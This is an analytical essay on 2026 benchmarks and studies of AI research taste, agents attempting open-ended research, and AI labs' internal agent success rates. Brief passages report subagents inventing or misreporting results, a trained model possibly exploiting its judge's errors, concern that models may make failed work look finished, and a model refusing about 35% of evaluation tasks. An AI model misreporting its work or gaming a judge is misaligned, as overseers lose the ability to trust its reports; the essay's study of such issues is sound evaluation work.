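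*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a benchmark that covers much more of science, with 17,429 questions based on 4,760 advances in eight disciplines. Some require predicting whether a particular result will appear by a given date. GPT-5.4 got 49.1% of these right, while answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can reason well about existing science and still be poor at forecasting new advances.

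The yes-or-no questions may not test foresight well, though. Many of the false statements change a detail of a real finding, such as whether a new kind of drug strengthened opioid pain relief in mice. GPT-5.4 scored 50.3% on results from before its training cutoff, which it could have read about, hardly better than on later ones. Its trouble with later results may therefore have more to do with fine detail than with foresight.

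### Questions from agents' own mistakes

Most failures are never published, but the records of agents' work include them. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such records in *The Tasteful Agent* to build TASTE-BENCH, a set of 502 questions about software engineering and machine-learning research. Each question presents a point in an agent's run where it could go in two directions, and the task is to predict which will turn out better.

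One of Pan and colleagues' questions comes from a task in which an agent repairs a language model. The task's designers damaged the model's embedding, a table that turns each word fragment into a list of numbers, and this raised the model's prediction error from about 2.55 to 10.5. The agent can train the model on a sample of text, and it has a smaller, undamaged model for reference.

1. They take two attempts at the task by the same model, one more successful than the other.
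2. GPT-5.6 Sol reads both attempts and finds the point where they part. Here the agent has just learned that filling the table with random numbers makes things worse. It has also noticed that the damaged table's numbers are smaller than the reference model's, and suspects that somebody scaled them down.
3. Sol describes the two directions in neutral terms. One is to train the damaged table while leaving the rest of the model alone. The other is to multiply the whole table by various factors and keep the best version.
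4. Four other models choose between these descriptions without seeing the task or the run. If all four choose correctly, the question goes, because its wording gives the answer away.
5. The same four models then see everything, including how both attempts ended. The question stays only if all four agree with its label.

Training is the right answer here because it reduced the error to 7.38, while the best rescaling left it at 10.15. A model might get this wrong because the agent's last message proposes rescaling and an earlier attempt at training had run out of time. But training can help even if nobody knows what the damage was, whereas rescaling can undo only one kind.

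About two-thirds of the questions come from single runs in which an agent tried one direction, failed, and then switched to another that worked. In these questions, the wrong answer is always a direction that a fairly capable agent chose first.

Sol came first of 14 models with 59.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 59.5%. If each order counts separately, Sol was right 65.2% of the time. Sol may have had an advantage because it also wrote the questions. Across 11 of the models, scores correlated at 0.63 with those on a popular coding benchmark, so TASTE-BENCH may measure something besides coding skill. With so few models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.89.

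These scores may understate how well models choose in practice, because step 4 removes easy cases. In one part of the benchmark, the four filtering models picked the better direction 76% to 86% of the time from the wording alone. On the questions left after filtering, they were right 35% to 64% of the time. Either Sol's wording often gave away the answer or many of the decisions were fairly obvious. If they were obvious, an agent doing real work would make the right choice more often than it does on TASTE-BENCH.

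Pan and colleagues also had a model rate how far ahead one would need to see to answer each question correctly. Average accuracy fell from 62.3% where a decisive fact was already in the record to 21.0% where the answer required further work. The second figure is surprisingly low. Sol gave the same answer in both orders on 89% of all questions. If it was equally consistent on the 69 hardest ones, guessing would have scored about 45%, so its score of 21.7% means it usually preferred the direction that lost.

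That could be poor judgement, but a sensible decision can also turn out badly. Many questions compare just one run in each direction, so some labels may reflect luck. Two people reviewed a sample of 100 questions and, after seeing summaries of the outcomes, agreed with the label in 170 of 172 clear judgements. This supports the claim that the labels match what happened, but it doesn't show which direction was the better bet at the time or how often people would have chosen it.

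### Answers from reviewers, editors and citations

Researchers have to rely on people's opinions to test judgement about whether a study was well designed or worth doing, because a benchmark result can't show either.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge if a proposal's planned experiments could properly test its hypothesis. The 1,099 proposals come from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the results removed. The right answers are based on the conference reviewers' soundness scores. With an ordinary prompt, the 12 models tested approved 91.8% of the good proposals but also 74.0% of the weak ones. A stricter prompt cut approvals to 19.9% of the weak proposals, but also to 36.2% of the good ones.

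The gap between the approval rates for good and weak proposals shows how well the models told them apart. It was 17.8 percentage points with the ordinary prompt and 16.3 with the strict one, so on average the strict prompt made the models approve fewer proposals but did not make them better at telling good from weak. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, with a gap that grew from 25 points to 39. GPT-5.4 had a gap of 39 points with the ordinary prompt but rejected every proposal with the strict one.

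The reviewers had read the full papers, so disappointing results may have lowered some of their scores. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged weak.

A judge's strictness also matters in a test based on journal decisions. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, turned papers from eight fields into short pitches that gave the question and the theory but no results. Models then had to identify which of four journal tiers had published each paper. In management, 11 leading models averaged 31.1% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members reached 41.6% by majority vote, excluding ties.

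When asked instead which of two pitches had appeared in the better journal, untrained models were right 74% to 79% of the time. They could rank ideas fairly well but were poor at judging where one tier ended and the next began. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. Near-chance results on the four-way test are therefore better evidence about models' grasp of journal standards than about their ability to recognise a better idea.

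A journal's rank is a rough guide to the value of an idea, since good papers appear in minor journals and editors have their own preferences. The full text of a paper also contains information that no one has when choosing a project, such as the quality of its exposition. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a model's verdict on finished finance papers helps predict publication in the top three journals, and the predictive information is in its judgements of correctness and exposition.

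Citations reflect what other researchers found useful, but also what was fashionable. The speed of citation is a worse measure, because researchers cite a method they can apply at once sooner than an idea that takes years to absorb. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares papers from the same field and period, which removes some of the distortion. GPT-5.4 picked the more cited paper in 81.6% of these comparisons.

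This score is much higher than most others for untrained models, but the task is easier than choosing a project. The models receive titles and abstracts, and an abstract often reports how well the method worked. GPT-5.4's training data may also have included evidence of which papers became famous, since the test papers date from before 2025 and Wu and colleagues give the model's training cutoff as August 2025.

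### How much 92 pairs can show

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to make expert judgement more reliable before using it as an answer key. The task in their benchmark, which is separate from TASTE-BENCH, is to identify which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each one.

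At first, the researchers agreed on the better proposal only 53% of the time, barely above chance. They discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. When a researcher felt strongly confident after this discussion, researchers from the other pair agreed 68% of the time. The benchmark keeps only strongly confident judgements in which the two scores differ by at least two points. This leaves 92 pairs of proposals, on which Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the label 77% of the time.

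Recordings of the discussions show that about a third of the experts' disagreements came from misread proposals, unclear writing or unfamiliarity with earlier work, all of which discussion can clear up. Another 23% came from different expectations about matters of fact, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. Experiments could settle many of these, but not the 21% that came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and tractability. An answer key based on results would miss this part of taste, and one based on expert judgment would have to favor some experts' weightings over others'.

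Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, with 60%. The standard error of that score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.051,

so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, and the result barely clears chance. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 55 of the 92 pairs right about 4% of the time. With 19 independent coin-tossers, there is roughly an even chance that the best would do that well.

The true uncertainty is greater, because the 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs. A model that misjudges one such proposal can get many pairs wrong. If the pairs carry only as much information as 46 independent ones, the interval widens to 46–74%. A benchmark would need about 190 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model with 60% accuracy from one that guesses.

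Some other results suggest that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it saw one proposal at a time. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. To average 60% overall, it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 right.

In those 18 pairs, both proposals answer the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question, even though they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Some of the gap between models and people may therefore come from this overweighting, which a better prompt could fix, but 18 pairs are too few to be sure.

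The human figure of 77% is also an estimate. For many pairs, no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so the figure often compares one person's score with another's. On the 50 pairs where the same outside researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. By either figure, the researchers probably still outperform Fable 5 at this task.

The task is to predict the preferences of ten researchers from two research programmes, who may share mistakes because they work in the same circles. METR's judgement tasks have a similar limitation. On such a test, a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

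### Teaching taste with past decisions

People usually acquire research taste over years of doing research. Models can get better at these tests after seeing a few thousand examples, as the following results show:

| | Source of the answers | Before training | After training, similar questions | After training, further afield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Results in papers | 51.9% | 77% | 63.6% (unpublished ideas) |
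| Mule and colleagues | Leaderboards | 20.1% | 77.1% | 45.7% (outside language tasks) |
| Pan and colleagues | Agents' runs | 30.0% | 47.9% | – |
| Gong and colleagues | Journal tiers in management | about 25% | 59.2% | 32–38% (other social sciences) |
| Tong and colleagues | Citations | 69.7% | 82.7% | 83.1% (later papers) |

The rows aren't comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty and Gong and colleagues offer four options instead of two. Some of the gains also come from more consistent answers. The untrained model in the second row scored below 25%, which suggests that it often chose by position, and training largely corrected this.

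Gong and colleagues trained three models in each of eight fields for about $80 and 72 hours on a graphics processor. A laboratory with good records of its own experiments could afford to train similar models.

Pan and colleagues found that better choices led to better work. They had their trained model advise an agent on 41 programming tasks that were not in its training data. The agent solved 14.6% of them without advice, 33.7% with the model's advice and 39.0% with advice that was always right.

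However, the advice covered decision points known from earlier runs on the same tasks, and a new project has no such list. The trained model also delivered nearly 80% of the possible benefit, although it answered only about 62% of similar questions correctly in a single order. Part of the benefit may have come from telling the agent where the difficult choices were.

Training models directly on the right answers has worked better than teaching them to explain their choices. GPT-4.1 scored about 48% when Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it on both written reasoning and answers, compared with 77% on answers alone. Gong and colleagues got 40.3% from reinforcement learning with written reasoning and 59.2% from direct training on journal tiers. They see this as evidence that taste is partly tacit, meaning that a field's decisions reflect it but the field's members can't fully put it into words.

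Another explanation is that the reasoning was bad. GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations that Wen's team used, when its own choices were close to guesses. Evidence on whether longer reasoning helps is also mixed. More reasoning helped Fable 5 on TASTE, but raising Sol's reasoning setting from lowest to highest barely changed its accuracy on TASTE-BENCH (−0.2 points).

### Does trained taste carry over to other research?

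Tong and colleagues report that their model's judgement generalises to fields it was not trained on, but Gong and colleagues found little generalisation. Their models trained on management averaged between 32% and 38% in the seven other social sciences, while leading models without this training score about 32%. The largest model generalised best, so judgement in different fields may share a small component that larger models are better at learning.

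The type of label could explain the difference. A citation means roughly the same thing in physics as in computer science, but each field has its own journals, which publish different topics. A model might do well in management by learning which topics each journal tends to publish, without learning anything about the quality of ideas. Gong and colleagues argue that if surface cues were enough to predict the answer, untrained models would do well too. This doesn't rule out the shortcut, because a model may not learn these patterns until it is fine-tuned.

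Mule and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 45.7% on benchmarks outside language, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, about the same as GPT-5. They count it as a success that such a small model could match a leading one. But on the main test, their trained models chose the same idea in either order more than 85% of the time. If the same was true on these other benchmarks, guessing with that consistency would score about 43%, so neither model showed much ability to pick the better idea.

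One of their trained models did better on the questions Wen's team had collected, scoring 67.5%. It had seen none of these ideas in training, so some of what it learned carried over to other people's data. However, its explanations often lapsed into superficial remarks, such as that one idea was more recent, even when the descriptions gave no dates. Papers usually report that their new method wins, so a model could do well on both sets of questions just by recognising newer-sounding ideas.

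On TASTE-BENCH, the trained model improved on tasks it had never seen, but those tasks came from the same 11 software projects as its training examples. It may have learned general lessons about programming or patterns specific to those projects. Testing it on a new project would help distinguish between these explanations.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that a laboratory could train a useful judge for a field with plenty of past results. They are much weaker evidence that a model could learn general research taste that it could apply in a new field. AGI would need this general taste because many important research decisions arise in areas with little past work to learn from.

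### From choosing ideas to having them

Researchers usually have more than two ideas to choose from. Suppose a laboratory has eight, and a model compares them in a knockout tournament. The best idea has to win three rounds, so if the model is right with probability p each time, independently, the best idea wins the tournament with probability

p³.

If eight ideas are compared in pairs in a three-round knockout, the best idea has a 12.5% chance of winning when coin tosses decide each comparison, 22% when a model with 60% accuracy decides and 46% when the model's accuracy is 77%. Even an unreliable model can therefore save a lot of money when experiments are expensive, provided its accuracy holds up on the laboratory's own ideas and the eight ideas aren't all bad.

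CUSP suggests that proposing ideas is harder for models than choosing between them. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79.2% of the time when asked which of four approaches had solved a scientific problem. When it had to propose an approach itself, it averaged 5.04 out of 10, and only 3.3 for how closely the proposal matched what scientists did. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, proposals became much more detailed and original, but the score for matching the real solution rose only from 2.2 to 3.3.

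The low score for matching is not conclusive, because a proposal that differs from the published solution might also have worked. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) allows for more than one good answer. A model reads the papers on a topic up to a certain date, writes five ideas, and gets credit for each one that resembles a later paper. But the test doesn't assess scientific value, so a model can get credit for predicting the obvious next step and none for an original idea that nobody else has for ten years.

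Tong and colleagues used their citation-trained judge to try to improve a second model's research ideas. They had the model write several follow-up ideas to a paper, used the judge to compare each idea with the others, and rewarded the winners. After this training, the model's ideas beat those of the untrained version in most comparisons, but the comparisons covered only proposals, and no experiments confirmed the results. A model trained this way may also learn to exploit the judge's errors, for example by proposing fashionable topics if the judge overrates them. Someone would have to carry out the ideas to find out, which would make the test slower and make the score depend partly on execution again.

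## AI agents given the questions of unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can turn a research question into a finding. Their method, called a shadow evaluation, gives an agent a large budget and the main question of a paper that isn't yet public. The paper's own authors then review the result like a conference submission. The team did this for two papers, and the reviewing authors firmly rejected the agents' work both times. The core team is at Princeton, and some of the coauthors at UK AISI suggested the idea behind the method.

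Some developers have instead sent their agents' papers to conferences for blind review. An acceptance is weak evidence because reviewing is erratic. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Agents can also write papers cheaply. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and can report only the acceptances.

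### The two questions

One question, from a group that includes researchers at UK AISI, was about a language model's persona, meaning stable habits such as caution or cheerfulness. Training a model further on cheerful text changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and researchers can treat that change as a direction in the space of all possible weights. The question was whether such directions can describe and control a persona. The agent had to produce a method for shifting behaviour through the weights, evidence on whether the directions work independently and in combination, and a test of how they affect a behaviour it hadn't trained the model for.

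The other question came from a group at the University of Toronto and concerns TabPFN, a kind of model that makes predictions from tables. Suppose a hospital gives the model records of adult patients with known outcomes, and the model predicts the outcomes of new patients. The predictions may get worse without anyone noticing if the hospital starts admitting children, but they may stay as good as before if it only admits more patients from a neighbouring town. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off only when accuracy falls and that works without the new patients' outcomes. The alarm also had to make use of a distinctive property of this kind of model.

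Both questions came with a description of what a good answer should contain. The agents had to choose hypotheses, data and experiments, but they did not have to choose a problem worth working on.

### Budget and instructions

The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent had a Linux machine, web access, $3,000 for its own running costs and separate credits for GPUs. It could delegate work to subagents and check at any point how much time and money it had left.

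The agent's goal was to write a paper good enough for a top AI conference. Under its instructions, it had to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough. It also had to follow length limits and get its drafts reviewed by three outside AI tools and by a subagent that saw only the finished paper.

Nobody gave either agent hints about its question, but the team stepped in three times: to work around a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable final draft.

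### One run in order

The TabPFN agent began well. It read the literature and proposed several signals inside the model that might reveal a harmful change in the data. The human authors had tried similar ideas early in their project.

The agent then tested its ideas quickly, mostly on real tables that it had altered. It gave up its most ambitious aim within ten hours and had rejected all six approaches it considered within 14. It had more than 100 hours left but never looked for another approach. It decided to write a paper arguing that looking inside the model gives no advantage.

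The agent had little trouble with the engineering. When four rented machines kept crashing, it traced the crashes to a missing system directory and fixed the problem.

The agent then sent a first draft to AI reviewers and went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "Weak Reject". After the first draft, repeating the experiment on a second model briefly seemed to overturn the main finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues found that both agents responded to serious criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than redesigning the research. The TabPFN agent's last self-review still objected that failing with six hand-designed signals doesn't prove that no signal works.

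The agent stopped three and a half hours before the original deadline. Given another day, it kept revising, got one more "Weak Reject" and submitted. It had spent $1,235 of its $3,000, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

### Why the authors rejected the papers

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
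| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, agreed from experience that the signals the agent tried don't work. But Nguyen called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failures that no working signal exists.

Another of the paper's findings is true but nearly trivial. The agent reported that an alarm can't detect a change in outcomes, such as one caused by a new treatment, if the patients' records look the same as before. This follows directly, because the alarm isn't given the outcomes.

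The agent also proposed its own alarm, based only on how confident the model is in its predictions. Nguyen thought it was either identical to one published method or part of another. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

In the other paper, the reviewer David Africa found the choice of traits, measures and data hard to justify. The agent had picked five traits by hand, and its results didn't hold up when it expanded the set to ten. It measured a trait mainly by counting words from a list. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so this measure could show success even if nothing else about the model's behaviour had changed. In the agent's own comparison, changing the weights worked no better than a rival method, which left the purpose of the new approach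 unclear.

One result did interest Africa. The agent had trained a model to write in the style of a misaligned AI, and the model picked up the style without becoming harmful in other ways.

### Taste, planning and following instructions

Several of the failures concern research taste. The agents could think of reasonable hypotheses, but they didn't see how much evidence it takes to reject one, and they relied on quick tests when they had enough money left for larger ones. Suppose two of an agent's six ideas would work, and a quick test detects a working idea only 30% of the time. The agent will then reject both working ideas 49% of the time. With a larger test that detects a working idea 80% of the time, this falls to 4%.

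The agents also misjudged which criticisms mattered. The AI reviews contained many of the objections that the experts later raised, but mixed in with minor complaints, and the agents gave serious and minor points similar weight. Both agents also relied too much on the most lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

Other failures were in planning, a part of long-horizon agency. The persona agent set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent started over when its reviews stayed bad, and both stopped with time and money left. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models are bad at judging how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text by people, who work much more slowly. The lack of a score may also have contributed. Claude Fable 5, which could always see whether it was making progress, kept finding improvements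 on the NanoGPT speedrun for over a week, though it was also a stronger model.

The agents also broke plain instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent never used the credit it had for the best reviewing tool. These lapses are weak evidence about taste, and a program that checks page counts could prevent some of them.

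The agents reported their results more honestly than many of the team's collaborators had expected. Before the runs, seven of the 11 who answered a question about this thought an agent would report its results selectively. The team found no sign of that in the logs, and both agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught all five.

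### Can AI reviewers recognise good research?

The agents' self-reviews never recommended acceptance, and the experts agreed that the papers weren't good enough. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts as a reward in training, and agents might then improve quickly at work that no program can check.

Two bad papers can't show whether the reviewers have this ability, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times. GPT-5.4 did reject every proposal when Ho and colleagues gave it a strict prompt. A simple check would be to give the same reviewers the human authors' papers, in the same format, and see whether the verdicts are more favorable.

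### Too few ideas, or stuck on one?

The coauthors disagree about why the agents didn't recover from their early failures. The paper describes a lack of creative problem-solving, but some coauthors see faulty reasoning, or "epistemic lock-in", where an agent settles on an early view and can't properly use evidence against it.

The good hypotheses at the start are evidence against a general lack of creativity. But Africa observed that the persona agent's ideas became narrower and less interesting as it discarded earlier ones, which could mean that it had run out of good ideas. Its one late attempt at something new, a nine-hour test of a different method during the extra day, failed.

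To help separate these explanations, evaluators could stop a run after the first day and give the data and failed results to a fresh agent that hasn't seen the first one's reasoning. If fresh agents often found promising new approaches, the first agent was probably stuck, but if they proposed the same weak ideas, the model probably lacked better ones. Regular restarts could help a stuck agent and are easy to add to a scaffold, while a shortage of ideas probably calls for a better model. The agents in these runs could already start subagents with a clean memory, but they rarely used them to start over.

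### Model or scaffold?

The scaffold could have caused some of these failures. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the persona run, and the agent lost some of its memory each time. The run with more restarts got the lower score, though the team saw no real difference in quality between the two papers. One reader of AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter where the team presented the study, argued that budgeting time and deciding when work is good enough belong to the scaffold as much as to the model. The team agreed that the two should be tested together and said it doesn't make claims about models alone.

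To check, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending nearly all of its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars to write the paper. It improved on the first runs by finding a dataset with a real change in it, but its experiments were again too small, and it too ended with a negative result and nothing new.

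That makes it unlikely that OpenClaw's bug explains the main result. But the repeat changed both the model and the scaffold, so it can't show how much each contributes. Running each model several times in each scaffold would give a better answer. After some trial runs, the team also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw scaffold. It had little success because it made sweeping changes based on single examples. Raising Opus 4.8's reasoning effort helped more. In trial runs without reasoning, the papers were too poor to send to the authors.

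Scaffolds have since improved in ways that could help with forgotten instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new option in Codex that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier work, instead of relying on summaries that can lose details such as a page limit. But searching earlier work won't help an agent recognize that its data are too weak to settle the question.

Newer models might do better. On 122 long professional tasks in Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, both in Codex. The smaller MiniMax M3.1 Flash passes 29.5% in each of two scaffolds, so on those tasks the choice between good scaffolds may matter less than the choice of model.

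Kirgis and colleagues planned follow-ups with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, and a publication list at Princeton University includes a research note on follow-up experiments. Fable 5 is awkward to test because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes another long-task evaluation, in which Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. Without special access, a shadow evaluation of Fable 5 might partly be another test of Opus 4.8.

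### How much two rejections can show

The team's essay about the study is titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Two papers alone are weak evidence for that claim. Before the runs, 12 collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If each paper independently had that chance, both would fail 49% of the time. Ruling out a 10% success rate at the usual 95% confidence level would take 29 rejections in a row.

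The reviews and logs provide stronger evidence than the count. Neither paper came close to acceptance, and similar mistakes appeared on two questions and with two models. This supports the narrower claim that mid-2026 agents in general-purpose scaffolds were bad at recovering when their first ideas failed. They might still do useful research on questions where a first idea works, or with a person to tell them when to start again.

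One advantage of this design is that the agents couldn't have memorised the answers or found them online. Another is that the reviewers had spent months on the same questions, although someone who has spent months on one approach may undervalue another. In a side comment to the team, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Africa said this wouldn't go in a real review, but it shows how easily a reviewer can judge an agent's work against their own project. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they were coauthors of the evaluation. Still, others can easily check many of their complaints, such as those about the hand-picked traits and the circular measure, and AI reviewers with no project to defend made both of these complaints.

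The study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. They say so in the paper, and they have released reviews, logs and code so that others can check their interpretation. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), Arvind Narayanan, one of the leaders, is "very open" to the possibility that agents' limits in judgement and creativity will change quickly. The team wants people who disagree with it to help run future evaluations.

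The most useful addition would be a human control group of AI researchers who hadn't worked on the question, given the same six days, computing power and instructions. The original authors had months, and nobody knows how often a good researcher could write a conference paper on an unfamiliar question in under a week. If the control group also scored 1s and 2s, the rejections would mostly show that the task was too hard for the time allowed. If they often scored 4 or more, the gap would be much better evidence that the agents lack something skilled researchers have.

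Outsiders would also help measure the reviewers' bias. If an AI rewrote every paper in the same style, the reviewers couldn't easily tell which ones came from agents, and a preference for their own approach would count against people and agents alike. At the $150 an hour that METR used for the speedrun, an outsider working six ten-hour days would cost $9,000, so five outsiders for each of the two questions would cost $90,000. That is expensive for a study of two papers, but the human results could serve as a baseline for later models as long as the questions stayed unpublished.

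A larger experiment from autumn 2026 found a similar weakness in originality. Over 12 weeks, agents from 35 laboratories carried out 936 studies. People set only the broad themes and budgets. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of human papers. The agents also tended to overstate negative results, as the TabPFN agent did.

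The two experiments gave different results on rigour. In the larger one, the agents' papers averaged 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour and the human papers 7.00, according to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). But the judges were two AI models, and they may have been too generous, as AI reviewers were in the shadow evaluations, where they mostly gave a "Weak Reject" to papers that experts scored even lower. If experts graded a sample of the 936 studies, their scores could show whether the agents' experiments were really more rigorous.

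## Records of AI research work at OpenAI and Anthropic

Shadow evaluations give agents a realistic job, but the first one covered only two papers. AI companies have much more evidence in the records of their own research, because their staff give agents real work every day. Nobody simplified these tasks to make them easy to grade, and most of the work is new, so agents can't have memorised the answers.

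These records are limited as evidence because researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and their choices change as agents improve. Outsiders also see only what the companies agree to publish. In November 2026 OpenAI reported on its own records, and METR reported on an 11-week investigation at Anthropic.

### What OpenAI counted

In September, OpenAI described how it calculates success rates from sessions in which people in its research organisation used coding agents. An AI classifier looks for evidence of whether the agent did what the researcher asked. OpenAI then groups the tasks by the estimated time they would have taken a person, whereas METR times people on its tasks where it can. The analysis left out sessions with an unclear outcome and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

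The November report has a longer series and an updated method, as Naam notes. It gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention from a person, so "on their own" is a demanding condition. Someone who corrects an agent's plan halfway through supplies some of the judgement, which makes the rate of unaided success the better measure of long-horizon agency.

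Success depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. Monitoring may be easier because the agent mostly has to notice when something goes wrong. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system, and a small mistake can break it.

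Leaving out unclear cases can change a success rate substantially. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, 20 have unclear outcomes, and 37 of the other 80 succeed. The reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be from 37% to 57%. Open-ended work probably has unclear outcomes more often than other work, so the tasks that depend most on research taste may be left out most often.

The classifier also makes mistakes. If it misjudged 10% of successes and 10% of failures, a reported rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% would mean a true rise from 16% to 45%. Constant error rates like these make progress look slower than it is. Progress could look faster than it is if newer models got better at making failed work look finished.

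### One set of figures, two rates of progress

The rates for the two ranges of task length are enough to draw a rough version of METR's success curve. If each range stands for its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the curve gives these horizons:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Both 80% figures are uncertain, because they are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those measured, and rounding in the published rates can shift them by several minutes. But the difference in growth would make sense if some tasks fail for reasons that a better model can't fix, such as an ambiguous or impossible request from a researcher, or a broken tool. Like the broken tasks in METR's suite,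 such failures limit the success rate even on very short tasks.

Google published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, but it covers only one period, so it shows no trend. Naam's 80% horizons of nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI come from these records. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Google's staff may also give their agents different work than OpenAI's staff do.

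### When researchers choose the tasks

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Sorting tasks by length doesn't correct for this, because tasks that each take three hours can differ greatly in difficulty.

Suppose that agents complete 80% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones. The overall rate then depends on the mix:

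| | Routine share of tasks | Success on routine tasks | Success on difficult tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, March | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| Company A, October | 43% | 80% | 20% | 46% |
| Company B, March | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Company B, October | 20% | 90% | 40% | 50% |

Company A's agents haven't improved, but their success rate has doubled because researchers hand over more routine work. Company B's agents have become twice as good at difficult tasks, but its researchers noticed and gave them more of those tasks, so the overall success rate stayed the same.

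In September, OpenAI said that its researchers increasingly delegated higher-level and longer tasks, which would lower the success rate. It also reported notable growth in technical help and monitoring, which had the highest success rates in November, and this growth would raise the overall rate. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

Use grew enough to change the mix of jobs that researchers gave to agents. Infobae reports that by October each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. At peak times, more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once. Researchers who use agents 11 times as much have probably run out of jobs that are obviously suitable for agents, which is some reason to think the real gain in ability is at least as large as the reported one. But someone supervising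 many agents at once may prefer to give them jobs that need little attention.

OpenAI could correct for part of the problem by publishing monthly success rates for each kind of task and calculating the overall rate with a fixed mix. If routine tasks were given half the weight in every month, Company B's rate would rise from 50% to 65%. This doesn't help if researchers pick easier tasks within a category. For a stronger check, OpenAI could save a random sample of real tasks, with the code as it was at the time, and give the same sample to each new model. That is difficult for work that depends on a live training run, but it should be possible for much of the programming.

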